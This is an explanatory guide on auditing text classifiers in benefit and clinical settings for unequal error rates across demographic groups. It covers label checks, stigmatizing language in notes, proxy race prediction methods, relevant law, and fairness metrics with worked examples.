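Appeals often bring new evidence without extra work by the agency, but only for people who appeal. If all 10 people wrongly refused in group A appeal and win, but only 10 of the 30 wrongly refused in group B do, the appeal records will show 10 errors in each group. Equal numbers of successful appeals are therefore little reassurance unless the agency also knows who didn't appeal. Appeal outcomes are still useful for finding particular kinds of mistakes, and a high success rate in one group is a warning.

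Where the answer is a matter of judgment, two or more annotators should label some of the same files independently. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two annotators agree on 92.5 percent of files and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is (0.925 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.85. Kappa is worth calculating separately for each group. If annotators agree on 95 percent of files from group A and 80 percent from group B, the labels for group B are less reliable, whichever annotator is right. High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are correct, because annotators trained on the same guidance can make the same mistake.

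Statistical screens can also check labels without reviewers. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, used a small neural network to estimate how many records a model would need to learn the pattern in each group. If a label selects similar people from both groups, the two estimates should match. The researchers tried this on the health cost problem with 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the data. Among patients at high risk by total cost, the estimates for Black and white patients differed by a factor of about 1.4. When they used chronic conditions as the label, the estimates did not differ significantly.

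Comparing candidate labels this way takes little effort, but the researchers already knew which label Obermeyer and colleagues had found to be biased. The screen also works only if the candidates include a better label, so an agency that has only past approvals still has to reopen files.

### Comparing the text between groups

The same sample of files can show whether the writing differs between groups. Most of these comparisons need only simple counts.

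| What to compare | What to count | What else might explain a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Median number of words, by type of document | Longer templates at some hospitals |
| Missing evidence | Files with no scan, test result or specialist's letter | Different conditions; pages lost in scanning |
| Spelling | Condition names that software cannot match to the official list | Handwriting that the scanner misread |
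| Language | Files with translated pages, pages in another language or a note that an interpreter was present | Local differences in interpreter services |
| Judgmental wording | People whose file has at least one such passage | Different diagnoses; pasted text |

An explanation doesn't make a gap harmless. If one group's files are short because its members rarely see specialists, no one has written anything prejudiced, but the classifier still has less evidence to work with. A word-weighting model built around medical findings will tend to give a two-page file a lower score than a ten-page file about the same injury. (Spelling comes up again in the audit of Social Security's quick disability model.)

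The agency should compare similar files, matching them by condition, type of form and year, and by hospital or office if there are enough files. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) compared nursing notes for similar Black and white patients. In notes from a Boston hospital, the word "husband" was more common for white women, partly because more of them were married. Among married women, the word still appeared in the notes of 64 percent of white patients and 50 percent of Black patients.

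Counting people rather than words also helps, because staff often copy old text into new notes. If a nurse calls a patient rude once and colleagues paste the sentence into 30 later notes, a word count will show 31 uses of "rude" from one remark. Standard lists of emotional words are also unreliable in medical files, where "pain", "failure" and "shock" usually describe a patient's condition rather than a writer's attitude.

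### Judgmental wording

Researchers have mostly looked for stigmatizing language with word lists. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) cite two 2022 studies as examples of this approach, one by Himmelstein and colleagues and one by Sun and colleagues, and draw on both for their own list. Adam and colleagues describe earlier research in which notes about Black patients were much more likely to contain negative descriptions and signs that the doctor mistrusted the patient.

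Word lists can find candidate passages quickly, but someone needs to read them in context. In the Boston notes, "very difficult" appeared in the notes of 4.9 percent of Black patients and 3.9 percent of white patients. "Difficult stick", which means the patient's veins are hard to reach with a needle, appeared for 2.4 percent of Black patients and 1.1 percent of white patients. A count of "difficult" would combine a possible insult with a practical warning to the next nurse.

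In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) had people read whole notes. They collected 366 hospital notes about gender-expansive patients (including transgender and nonbinary people) and 388 notes about other patients with a roughly similar mix of age, race and language. The readers found stigmatizing language in 62.3 percent of the notes about gender-expansive patients and 25.5 percent of the others.

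Much of the difference came from misgendering, such as calling a transgender woman "he". Without it, the figure for gender-expansive patients fell to 41.8 percent, still well above the 25.5 percent for other patients. Remarks about not following medical advice appeared in 27.9 percent of gender-expansive patients' notes and 12.4 percent of other patients' notes. After adjustment for age, race and language, the odds of stigmatizing language other than misgendering were about twice as high for gender-expansive patients as for others (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.9).

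The study is good evidence of a difference in these notes, but weaker evidence of how large the difference is among all patients. The researchers found gender-expansive patients by searching for words such as "transgender", so they missed people whose notes never mention gender identity. The researchers also did not adjust for diagnosis, although words such as "agitated" may be more common in psychiatric emergencies. The coders had to establish each patient's gender identity to judge misgendering, so they knew which group the patient was in.

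Reading every file is slow, so an agency may want software to do it. Landi and colleagues had clinicians label short passages as stigmatizing, privileging (favorable to the patient) or neutral, then compared several language models. GatorTron, a model already trained on clinical text, did best after fine-tuning on 60 percent of the passages from maternity notes at a New York hospital system. It reached an F1 score of 0.96 on maternity passages not used in its training. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. Prompting much larger models worked less well.

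The detector's score, however, fell below 0.70 on discharge notes from a Boston hospital. The same word can be a clinical description in one department and a criticism in another. A detector that works on maternity notes may do worse still on disability claims, where much of the text comes from the claimant. An agency would need to label a few hundred of its own passages before it could trust the detector's counts.

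Detectors of stigmatizing language can also make more errors for one group than for another. Xue and colleagues tested one on about 150 notes and found that, before adjustment, its false positive rates for gender-expansive and other patients differed by 15.8 percentage points. If 25 percent of the notes in each group contain stigmatizing language, a 16-point difference in false positive rates among the other 75 percent would create a false gap of 12 points between the groups. The agency should therefore read a sample of flagged and unflagged passages from each group before it reports a difference.

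### Why deleting race words doesn't hide race

Adam and colleagues tested whether a classifier can treat racial groups differently even if its text never mentions race, which agencies sometimes assume is impossible. They used nursing notes on about 28,000 patients in Boston and 30,000 at Columbia University Medical Center in New York. They deleted words such as "Black", "African-American", "Caucasian" and "White". At Columbia they also deleted area codes, neighborhoods and hospital names that could reveal race.

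They then trained models to predict the race that patients had reported. The best model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 at Columbia. An AUC of 0.83 means that for a randomly chosen pair of one Black and one white patient, the model will give the Black patient the higher score for "Black" 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease and asthma, which are more common among Black patients. Others were cultural, including "Baptist", "kosher" and "Russian". Words for redness, paleness and bruising strongly predicted that a patient was white. After the researchers removed the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes, the AUC was still 0.73, so deleting a short list of words doesn't hide patients' race in these notes.

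The researchers also showed ten redacted notes to 42 physicians, who identified the patient's race correctly 54 percent of the time and mostly said they were guessing. Adam and colleagues conclude that human reviewers may not notice when a model is relying on race. The comparison with the model is weaker than it appears, because the researchers chose four notes that the model got right, four that it got wrong and two on which it was undecided, so the physicians did about as well as the model on those ten. The result still suggests that redaction can help hide race from people who re-review files, although benefit claims contain names and addresses that nursing notes often lack.

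A simulation showed how these clues can carry label bias into a classifier. The researchers took real notes on 2,014 Black and 2,014 white adults and randomly assigned half of the patients an imaginary condition that called for treatment. They then made treatment less likely for Black patients who had the condition. Finally, they trained a model to predict treatment from the redacted notes and whether the patient had the condition.

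The model recommended treatment about 3 percentage points less often for Black patients when the gap in past treatment was 10 points, and nearly 10 points less often when the gap was 30. It reproduced only about a third of the bias because it could not infer race perfectly. At the same ratio, the 20-point gap between groups A and B would shrink to 6 or 7 points if the classifier had only indirect clues to group membership. The classifier could reproduce more of the gap if the wrongly refused files had something else in common, such as a missing scan.

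### What a difference in wording proves

These models could detect race because the researchers trained them to. A classifier trained to find urgent claims will use the same clues to race only if they help it predict its labels. The clues helped in the simulation because the labels depended on race, but they might have little effect if the labels are sound. A high AUC for race therefore shows that a classifier could use race but doesn't establish that it does.

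The same caution applies to judgmental wording. The classifier in the earlier back injury example ignored the verbs that doctors used to express doubt, but another classifier might lower or raise women's scores because of such verbs, depending on its training cases. To find out, a tester has to change the wording and see whether the score changes, then count errors in each group. Finding the listed words equally often in each group's text doesn't show that the classifier is unbiased, since it may rely on words that nobody thought to list.

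A difference in wording can still reveal a problem that tests of the classifier would miss. Adam and colleagues found no clinical reason for bruising and redness to be less common in Black patients, and they suggest that nurses may be overlooking these signs on darker skin, though their data cannot confirm this. If nurses are overlooking them, some patients' files lack evidence of real injuries, and an examiner who reopens the file won't find it either. The agency would need a new medical exam to detect those injuries.

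## Assigning people to groups when records do not say

An agency can't compare error rates between groups until it knows who belongs to each one, and its files often lack this information. Most forms include questions about age and sex, but fewer include race, ethnicity or first language, and people may leave those questions blank. The agency can ask people directly, link its files to another register, survey a sample, or predict each person's group from other information. These options are in order of preference, because prediction adds errors that asking the person avoids.

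### Asking, linking and surveying

Self-report works best because official statistics define race and ethnicity by how people describe themselves. The main difficulty is that some people won't answer, often because they fear discrimination. An agency can put the question on a separate, optional page and promise that neither the claims staff nor the classifier will receive the answer.

If another public body has already asked people which group they belong to, the agency may be able to link its records to theirs. *Differences in Disability Insurance Allowance Rates*, a Census Bureau working paper, linked Social Security disability applications from 2015 to 2019 to answers from the 2015 American Community Survey. Social Security has race data, but they are incomplete and may not represent all applicants. The linked data cover only applicants who took part in the 2015 survey, so they suit a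 study of the whole program better than a test of one classifier on a few thousand files.

Surveying the people in the test files is cheaper than asking every claimant, but those who reply may differ from those who don't. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups qualify for a fast track, and the classifier fails to flag 10 of them in group A and 30 in group B. If 70 percent of the flagged people reply but only 50 percent of the missed people do, the miss rates among those who reply will be about 7 and 23 percent, a gap of 16 points instead of 20. The agency knows the classifier's output for everyone, so it can correct for this by counting each reply from a missed person as two people (1 / 0.5) and each reply from a flagged person as about 1.4 (1 / 0.7). The correction won't work if missed people in group B reply less often than missed people in group A.

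### Predicting a group from a name and an address

The usual method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with the racial makeup of the area where they live. A later version, BIFSG, adds the first name. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give a formula equivalent to this one, where r is a group, "|" means "given" and "∝" means "is proportional to":

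P(r | surname, first name, place) ∝ P(r | surname) × P(first name | r) × P(place | r)

Take a woman called Denise Lee, with invented figures and only three groups.

| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people named Lee who are in the group | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Members of the group named Denise, per 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Members of the group who live in her census tract, per million | 10 | 50 | 10 |
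| Product of the three | 8 | 30 | 2 |
| Probability (product divided by the total, 40) | 20% | 75% | 5% |

Based on her surname alone, Denise is equally likely to be white or Asian. Adding her first name makes white the most likely group, at 50 percent, because few Asian people in this example are named Denise. Adding her address then makes Black the most likely group, because Black people are five times as likely as members of the other groups to live in her tract.

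Multiplying the figures is valid only if surname, first name and place are independent within each group, and often they are not. Relatives who share a surname may live near each other, and someone with a Korean surname is more likely than other Asian Americans to have a Korean first name. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Asian Americans with the surname Gupta, who are more likely than other Asian Americans to have high incomes and live in the eastern United States.

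The census figures also describe residents rather than the agency's claimants. If the agency knows the racial makeup of its claimants from a survey, it should use that instead of the national makeup. Rare surnames are also a problem, because the Census Bureau publishes racial shares only for names that appear at least 100 times. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) replace the surname table with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can generate. They then use the geographic distribution of names and groups to correct errors in the lists. They tested this on religious sects in Lebanon's voter registry as well as on American voters, so it may help agencies in countries with no official table of names.

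Xin and colleagues compared the group that BIFSG identified as most likely for each of 1.85 million North Carolina voters with the race the voter had reported. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Self-reported group | Voters | Labeled correctly | Labeled white |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | 91% |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 32% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 13% |
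| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 21% |
| Other | 54,639 | 13% | 41% |

The labels were correct for 81 percent of voters overall, but nearly a third of Black voters were labeled white. Language models may be more accurate. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, reports accuracy of up to 84.7 percent on samples of Florida and North Carolina voters balanced by group, compared with 68.2 percent for BISG. The language models were also less likely to label minorities in wealthier neighborhoods as white. An agency shouldn't send claimants' names to an outside company without legal authority, but it could run small models on its own computers. Dasanaike found that small models trained on the larger models' answers were also more accurate than BISG.

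### How predicted groups distort a gap

The agency can use the probabilities in two common ways. It can assign each person to the most likely group, so that Denise Lee counts as one Black claimant. Or it can weight each person by the probabilities, so that she counts as 0.75 of a Black claimant, 0.20 of a white one and 0.05 of an Asian one. If the classifier misses her, weighting adds 0.75 of a miss to the total for Black claimants.

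Either method can overstate or understate a gap. In the table below, 100 qualifying people live in each of two neighborhoods. Group A makes up 70 percent of the first and 30 percent of the second, and group B makes up the rest. The agency predicts each person's group from address alone. The gap is the percentage of group A that is flagged minus the percentage of group B that is flagged, in percentage points.

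| Flagged in first neighborhood (A / B) | Flagged in second neighborhood (A / B) | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 70% / 80% | 20% / 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| 80% / 60% | 80% / 60% | 20 | 8 | 3 |

The first two cases come from *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018), which uses them for loan approvals. The arithmetic is the same for a classifier's flags. In the first case, treatment depends only on the neighborhood. Assigning everyone in a neighborhood to the same group turns the difference between neighborhoods into a 100-point gap between groups, while weighting gives the right answer. In the second, group B does better than its neighbors in group A, but most of its members live where the classifier flags fewer people, and both methods overstate the gap. In the third, the two neighborhoods have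 the same flag rates and the whole gap is between neighbors, so both methods miss most of it.

The third case is a serious concern for text classifiers. If doctors at the same hospital write less about one group, the gap will be between people who live near each other, and predicting group mostly from address will hide it. Adding names to the prediction helps, but not enough. Chasalow and colleagues show that within one place, assigning people to their likeliest group always shrinks the measured gap, provided that names affect the outcome only through race. If 15 percent of the people labeled A belong to B and 25 percent of those labeled B belong to A, a true gap of 20 points will be measured as 20 × (1 − 0.15 − 0.25), or 12 points.

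Chen and colleagues predicted race from census tract for about 17 million mortgage applications. Assigning applicants to a single group overstated gaps in approval, while weighting them by their predicted probabilities understated the gaps. Raising the probability required for assignment from 50 to 90 percent increased the share of applicants without a group from 6.5 to 63 percent and tended to make the overstatement worse.

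Xin and colleagues found that using predicted race overstated one difference in car insurance quotes and understated another in the same dataset. They gave each North Carolina voter the average quote for their ZIP code, age and sex. Quotes for Black voters were $2.66 a month higher than for white voters by self-reported race, but $3.42 higher by predicted race. For Hispanic voters, the difference fell from $3.55 to $3.32 when predicted race was used.

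McCartan and colleagues offer a correction, which they tested on party registration in North Carolina. The share of Black voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher than the share of white voters. The most popular existing method estimated the gap at 24.1 points, and theirs estimated it at 48.5. Their method assumes that a person's surname does not help predict the outcome once race, address and other recorded characteristics are known. A classifier that reads the claimant's name could break that assumption, so the agency should remove names from the text or check whether changing them alters the output.

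Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, argue that a single estimate is usually unjustified because many different gaps would fit the same data. They calculate the range of possible gaps instead. Suppose the classifier flags 80 of the 100 people in the first neighborhood and 50 of the 100 in the second. With the 70/30 split, the 80 could include anywhere from 10 to all 30 members of group B. Across both neighborhoods, group A's flag rate could be anywhere from 30 points lower than group B's to 70 points higher. If the neighborhoods were split 95/5 and 5/95 instead, group A's rate would be 20 to 40 points higher, which is enough to establish a gap.

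When Kallus and colleagues applied this to mortgage approvals, using county and income to predict race, the ranges all contained the true gap but were too wide to rule out a gap of zero. Surnames, which the mortgage data lacked, would probably have narrowed them. An agency that gets wide ranges should spend its money on a survey. Even a few hundred self-reports would show how often the predictions are wrong, and whether they are wrong more often for people the classifier misses.

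### Predicting race from clinical notes

Hospitals could also predict race from patients' notes, as a Toronto team tried in 2026. *Building Fairer AI for Health Care*, the University Health Network's account of the study, explains that missing race data make it hard to evaluate models for different groups of patients. The researchers compared several language models that read a record as one continuous text with a model built around the record's division into sentences, notes and visits. The structured model was more accurate, and its accuracy varied less across groups. Adding a penalty for unequal errors during training helped some models and made others less accurate.

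UHN gives no accuracy figures for individual groups, and an agency would need them before using such a model to measure a gap. *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem*, a post by one of the researchers, reports that disparities also remained among groups defined by combinations of race, sex and age. These disparities corresponded to differences in how clinicians documented patients, and group size alone could not explain them.

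The post raises the objection that software that infers race from medical notes may encourage doctors to treat a social category as a biological fact. The patients also never chose to disclose their race. The researcher answers that refusing to infer race leaves inequality unmeasured where records are missing. That is a reasonable defense of a one-time audit with restricted access, but a poor reason to store a predicted race in a patient's record, where it could influence care.

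Predicting race from a patient's notes can also distort a test of another text classifier. If the notes are thin, the race model may put the patient in the wrong group and the classifier may miss the patient's illness. Because these errors are related, the measured gap between groups could be too large or too small. In the Boston nursing notes, Adam and colleagues found that adding a positive description of a patient's family sometimes changed the predicted race from Black to white. A test based on those predictions would partly compare patients whom nurses described warmly with patients whom they did not. Names and addresses are a safer basis for predicting race because they don't depend on the clinician's writing.

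Even assigning people to groups by name requires care. *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models* describes a cancer registry that recorded sex but not ethnicity. The classifier's developers predicted ethnicity from names with a tool trained on American census and voter data and Wikipedia, and tested the classifier on the 11,576 reports for which the tool gave an answer. They acknowledged that the tool has biases and treated the test as a starting point.

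### Disability, language and combined groups

Names and addresses are almost useless for inferring disability. Every claimant in a disability program reports a disability, so the useful comparison is between types, such as mental illness and back injury. The claim form may list the type, but diagnosis codes can miss most of the people with a condition, as they did for kidney injury. Taking the type from the medical notes brings back the problem of related errors.

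Language is a little easier to identify, because an agency can count people who used a translated form or asked for an interpreter, though it will miss those who struggled through in English or had a relative fill in the form. Surnames are a poor guide, since many people with Spanish surnames speak only English. Garies, Meaney and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing regular expression and machine learning approaches to predict immigrant status*, tried to identify immigrants from primary care records in Ontario, but immigrant status is an imperfect guide to language because many immigrants there grew up speaking English. For both disability and language, linking records to the American Community Survey is more promising, because the survey includes questions about each.

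Linking records requires permission, however. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* describes a model for hospital text that its developers could not test by group because the bodies that controlled the data refused, on privacy grounds, to let them link patient identifiers to the documents. The untested groups included people with disabilities, people who needed an interpreter and care home residents.

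Errors add up when groups are combined. If an agency correctly identifies 65 percent of Black claimants and 60 percent of claimants who speak little English, and the errors are unrelated, it will correctly identify only 39 percent of claimants who belong to both groups. Race and sex are easier to combine because sex is usually on file, but the race prediction may work differently for women, many of whom take a husband's surname. Abt Associates' *Insights on Racial and Ethnic Equity*, an analysis for Social Security, found that some predicted race probabilities were related to sex after allowing for other characteristics. This could reflect a real difference in who receives disability benefits or an error in the predictions.

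An agency with complete demographic labels for some files can test how much missing labels matter. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) does this for race, sex and the two combined. It compares the effect of hiding some labels with the ordinary variation between two training runs that have all the labels. If hiding labels changes the gap between groups much more than retraining does, the agency should not rely on the incomplete data.

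### What the law allows

EU data protection law prohibits organizations from processing data on ethnic origin, religion or health, including disability, unless an exception applies. The prohibition does not cover age, sex or language. Consent is one exception, but it is a weak one for a benefits office because people who depend on the office for money may not feel free to refuse. Predicting ethnicity is unlikely to avoid the prohibition, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive trait, such as a partner's name, receive the same protection.

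Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The article does not oblige claimants to disclose their ethnicity, so an agency may be allowed to test for bias by ethnicity and still lack the data.

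US credit law generally bars lenders from collecting data on applicants' race except for mortgages, where they must collect it, although Chen and colleagues note that lenders may voluntarily ask for it to check compliance. Regulators have therefore relied on predictions of race. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics questioned whether predicted race could support a penalty of that size.

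Those credit rules don't apply to benefit claims. A federal agency may add a voluntary question about race to a form, but it normally needs OMB's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, and the Privacy Act restricts how it stores, shares and matches the answers. The Affordable Care Act also requires federal health programs to collect race, ethnicity, sex, primary language and disability status "to the extent practicable". Federal analysts also predict race where an agency doesn't ask for it. McCartan and colleagues, who include Treasury staff, applied their method to tax records, which contain no race data, and found that Black and Hispanic filers were much less likely than white and Asian filers to claim the mortgage interest deduction.

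## Measuring whether errors fall unequally

Once an agency has labels it trusts and knows which group each person belongs to, it can count the classifier's errors in each group. Suppose it uses 10,000 past benefit claims to test a classifier that flags claims for a fast track. Group A made 8,000 of the claims, and 2,000 of those qualify for the fast track. The classifier flags 1,600 of the 2,000, plus 300 that don't qualify. Group B made the other 2,000 claims, and 300 of those qualify. The classifier flags 195 of the 300, plus 85 that don't qualify.

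| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | Missed / all who qualify | 400 / 2,000 = 20% | 105 / 300 = 35% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged / all who don't qualify | 300 / 6,000 = 5% | 85 / 1,700 = 5% |
| Precision | Correctly flagged / all flagged | 1,600 / 1,900 = 84% | 195 / 280 = 70% |
| Flag rate | All flagged / all claims | 1,900 / 8,000 = 24% | 280 / 2,000 = 14% |
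| Accuracy | Correct outputs / all claims | 7,300 / 8,000 = 91.25% | 1,810 / 2,000 = 90.5% |

The classifier misses 35 percent of the people in group B who are entitled to the fast track and 20 percent of those in group A, yet its accuracy is almost the same for both groups. Most claims in each group don't qualify, and the classifier is equally accurate on those, so the difference in missed claims barely affects overall accuracy. A classifier that flagged nobody would still be 75 percent accurate for group A and 85 percent accurate for group B.

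Accuracy also hid a gap between age groups at a hospital in Sydney. Goodman-Meza, Martinello and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs*, gave a prompted language model the discharge summaries of 859 infectious disease patients and asked whether each patient had ever injected drugs. One of the researchers had read every summary and found 149 who had. The model missed 14 of the 121 who were under 52 and 13 of the 28 who were 52 or older. Its sensitivity (the share of true cases found, or 1 minus the false negative rate) was therefore 0.88 for younger patients and 0.54 for older ones. Accuracy, calculated from the same counts, was 96.6 percent for the younger group and 96.9 percent for the older one.

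There were only 28 cases, but the gap is so large that chance probably doesn't explain it. The cause is less clear. Of the 27 missed cases, 17 involved past drug use, which may be more common among older patients, but the researchers did not break these errors down by age.

### Choosing a measure

The false negative rate matters most for a fast track, and the false positive rate matters most for fraud detection. The example classifier has the same false positive rate for both groups, so its results would be fairly reassuring for a fraud detector but worrying for a fast track.

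Precision matters to whoever acts on the flags. In group B, 30 percent of flagged claims don't qualify, compared with 16 percent in group A, and officials who notice this may start to distrust flags on group B's claims. An agency can track the flag rate every day because it needs no labels, but the rate reflects both errors and real differences in need. Here the flag rates differ mostly because 25 percent of group A qualifies, compared with 15 percent of group B.

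The false omission rate, the share of unflagged people who qualify, is easy to confuse with the false negative rate. The false omission rate is 6.6 percent in group A and 6.1 percent in group B, which would make group B look slightly better off.

The choice of which errors to compare varies even within one hospital. For sepsis alerts, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, recommend comparing missed cases at a fixed alarm rate. They focus on missed cases because every hour of delay in treatment leads to more deaths. Fixing the alarm rate is sensible because any classifier can miss fewer people by flagging more. A false positive from a model that predicts death in hospital can also do serious harm, such as prompting a premature conversation with the family about ending treatment.

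In *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services*, Field, Coston and colleagues (2023) tested four programs that find people's names in caseworkers' notes, which could help a caseworker locate relatives to take in a child. They counted missed names because a caseworker can ignore a wrong name but may never learn of a missing one. In notes on open cases, the widely used program spaCy missed 39 percent of Black clients' first names and 27 percent of white clients'. The best program missed 3.8 and 2.0 percent, respectively.

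The best program has a much smaller gap in error rates than spaCy when the rates are subtracted (1.8 percentage points instead of 11). The gap is larger when they are divided, because the best program misses Black clients' names 1.9 times as often, compared with 1.4 times for spaCy. Reporting both groups' error rates is useful because readers can then make either comparison.

Some auditors use an "80 percent rule", which comes from American employment law and originally compared hiring rates. A group passes if its rate is at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Goodman-Meza and colleagues applied this rule to sensitivity and found a ratio of 0.61 for older patients, which fails. But the rule can be lenient. In the 10,000-claim example, the classifier finds 65 percent of qualifying people in group B and 80 percent in group A. Group B passes with a ratio of 0.81, even though its qualifying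 members are 1.75 times as likely to be missed. The flag rates fail with a ratio of 0.59, although most of that difference reflects need.

The Sydney study also shows how easily auditors can misread a flag rate. By the article's own counts, the model flagged 42 percent of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients and 12 percent of others. The article reports that it flagged the Indigenous patients less often, because the column used for that comparison gives the share of patients the model did not flag. The reviewer had identified drug injection in 46 percent of the Indigenous patients and 15 percent of the others, so the difference in flag rates mostly matches the difference in the reviewer's labels.

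Researchers often report only one measure of fairness, which makes mistakes like these harder to catch. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Huang, Galal and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 12 studies and found that nine relied on a single measure.

### Calibration

The measures so far depend on the threshold. Calibration concerns the scores themselves, so it matters most when staff see the score or work through claims in score order. Within each group, it requires that

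number who qualify among people with score s / number of people with score s = s

If 200 claims from group B have scores of about 30 percent, about 60 of them should qualify. If 80 do, the scores are too low for group B, and a threshold that works for group A will exclude people in group B who are as likely to qualify as the people in group A who meet it.

An agency can check calibration by sorting each group's claims into score bands and comparing the average score in each band with the share of claims that qualify. The usual summary, expected calibration error, is the average difference across bands, weighted by the number of claims in each. Roy and colleagues point out that an average can hide one bad band. If 1,800 of group B's claims are in bands that are off by 1 point and 200 are in a band that is off by 15, the expected calibration error is only 2.4 points. The 15-point error may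 be harmless if that band is far from the decision threshold, but it could affect many decisions if the band is close.

Good calibration doesn't make a classifier useful. Suppose 25 percent of claims in group A and 15 percent in group B qualify. A classifier that gave every claim its group's percentage as a score would be perfectly calibrated, but it could not distinguish which claims within each group qualify.

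### Why the measures can't all be equal

Suppose the agency improves the classifier until it misses 20 percent of qualifying people in both groups and the false positive rate stays at 5 percent. In group B it now finds 240 of the 300 qualifying people and still wrongly flags 85 others. Precision is 74 percent (240 / 325) in group B and still 84 percent in group A.

This difference comes from the base rates. Group A has 3 non-qualifying claims for every qualifying one, and group B has 5.7, so the same false positive rate produces more wrong flags for each correct one. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship, where p is the base rate:

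false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have different values of p and the same precision, they can't also have the same false negative and false positive rates. For group B to reach 84 percent precision while missing 20 percent of qualifying people, its false positive rate would have to fall from 5 percent to 2.6 percent, or from 85 wrong flags to 45. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, group B's precision would be only 78 percent (300 / 385) even if the classifier found all 300 qualifying people.

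Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, which American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both claims were correct. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision made unequal error rates unavoidable.

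In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score across groups for people who qualify, and the same average score across groups for people who don't. A classifier can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect. The result also applies to people who assign risk scores.

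Equal flag rates conflict with other goals too. To flag 24 percent of group B, the classifier would have to flag 475 claims, and at least 175 of those flags would be wrong because only 300 claims qualify. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of these three conditions: equal flag rates at every threshold, equal error rates at every threshold, and scores that mean the same thing in each group.

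They also prove that a classifier can pass any finite list of fairness checks and still violate some other check. This is a good reason not to certify a classifier as "fair" just because it has passed five tests. Under the theorem, however, any difference between the groups' data counts as a potential violation, even a higher rate of kidney disease in one group. An agency only needs to eliminate the differences that cause harm in the decision at hand.

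Researchers dispute how much these theorems matter in practice. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that agencies rarely need exact equality, and show that allowing small gaps makes many combinations of error rates and precision possible. Suppose the classifier found 240 of group B's qualifying claims and wrongly flagged 60 others. Despite a 10-point difference in base rates, the groups would have the same false negative rate, false positive rates 1.5 points apart and precision 4 points apart. These differences would all fall within an agency's 5-point limit on each measure.

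Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which nearly meeting all the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) likewise finds that the conflict eases gradually as the required equality loosens. Both results fit Bell and colleagues' argument, because neither rules out the modest gaps an agency might tolerate. But arithmetic only shows which combinations are possible, and the agency still needs a classifier that finds 45 more qualifying people in group B with 25 fewer wrong flags. The files may not contain enough information to build one.

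A limit on the percentage-point gap between groups can also be too loose when errors are rare. If a fraud detector wrongly flags 1 percent of honest people in one group and 3 percent in another, the gap is only 2 points, but honest people in the second group are three times as likely to face an unjustified investigation.

Wrong labels can make base rates look different when they aren't, so an agency should check its labels before it blames a gap on base rates.

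### When base rates explain a gap

Chouldechova's formula can also help diagnose a gap in precision. If error rates are equal across groups, the group with the higher base rate should have the higher precision. If that group has the lower precision instead, the difference in base rates can't be the reason.

In *Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm*, Afshar, Sharma and colleagues (2022) tested SMART-AI, a classifier for detecting alcohol and drug misuse from the notes of a patient's first 24 hours in hospital. They ran it on 16,917 stays at a Chicago hospital in 2020, using screening questionnaire results as labels. The false positive rates below are recalculated from the other figures because the published rates are rounded to whole percentages.

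| | Black patients | White patients | Aged 45 or older | Aged 18 to 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of misuse | 7.2% | 5.7% | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| False negative rate | 18% | 19% | 18% | 16% |
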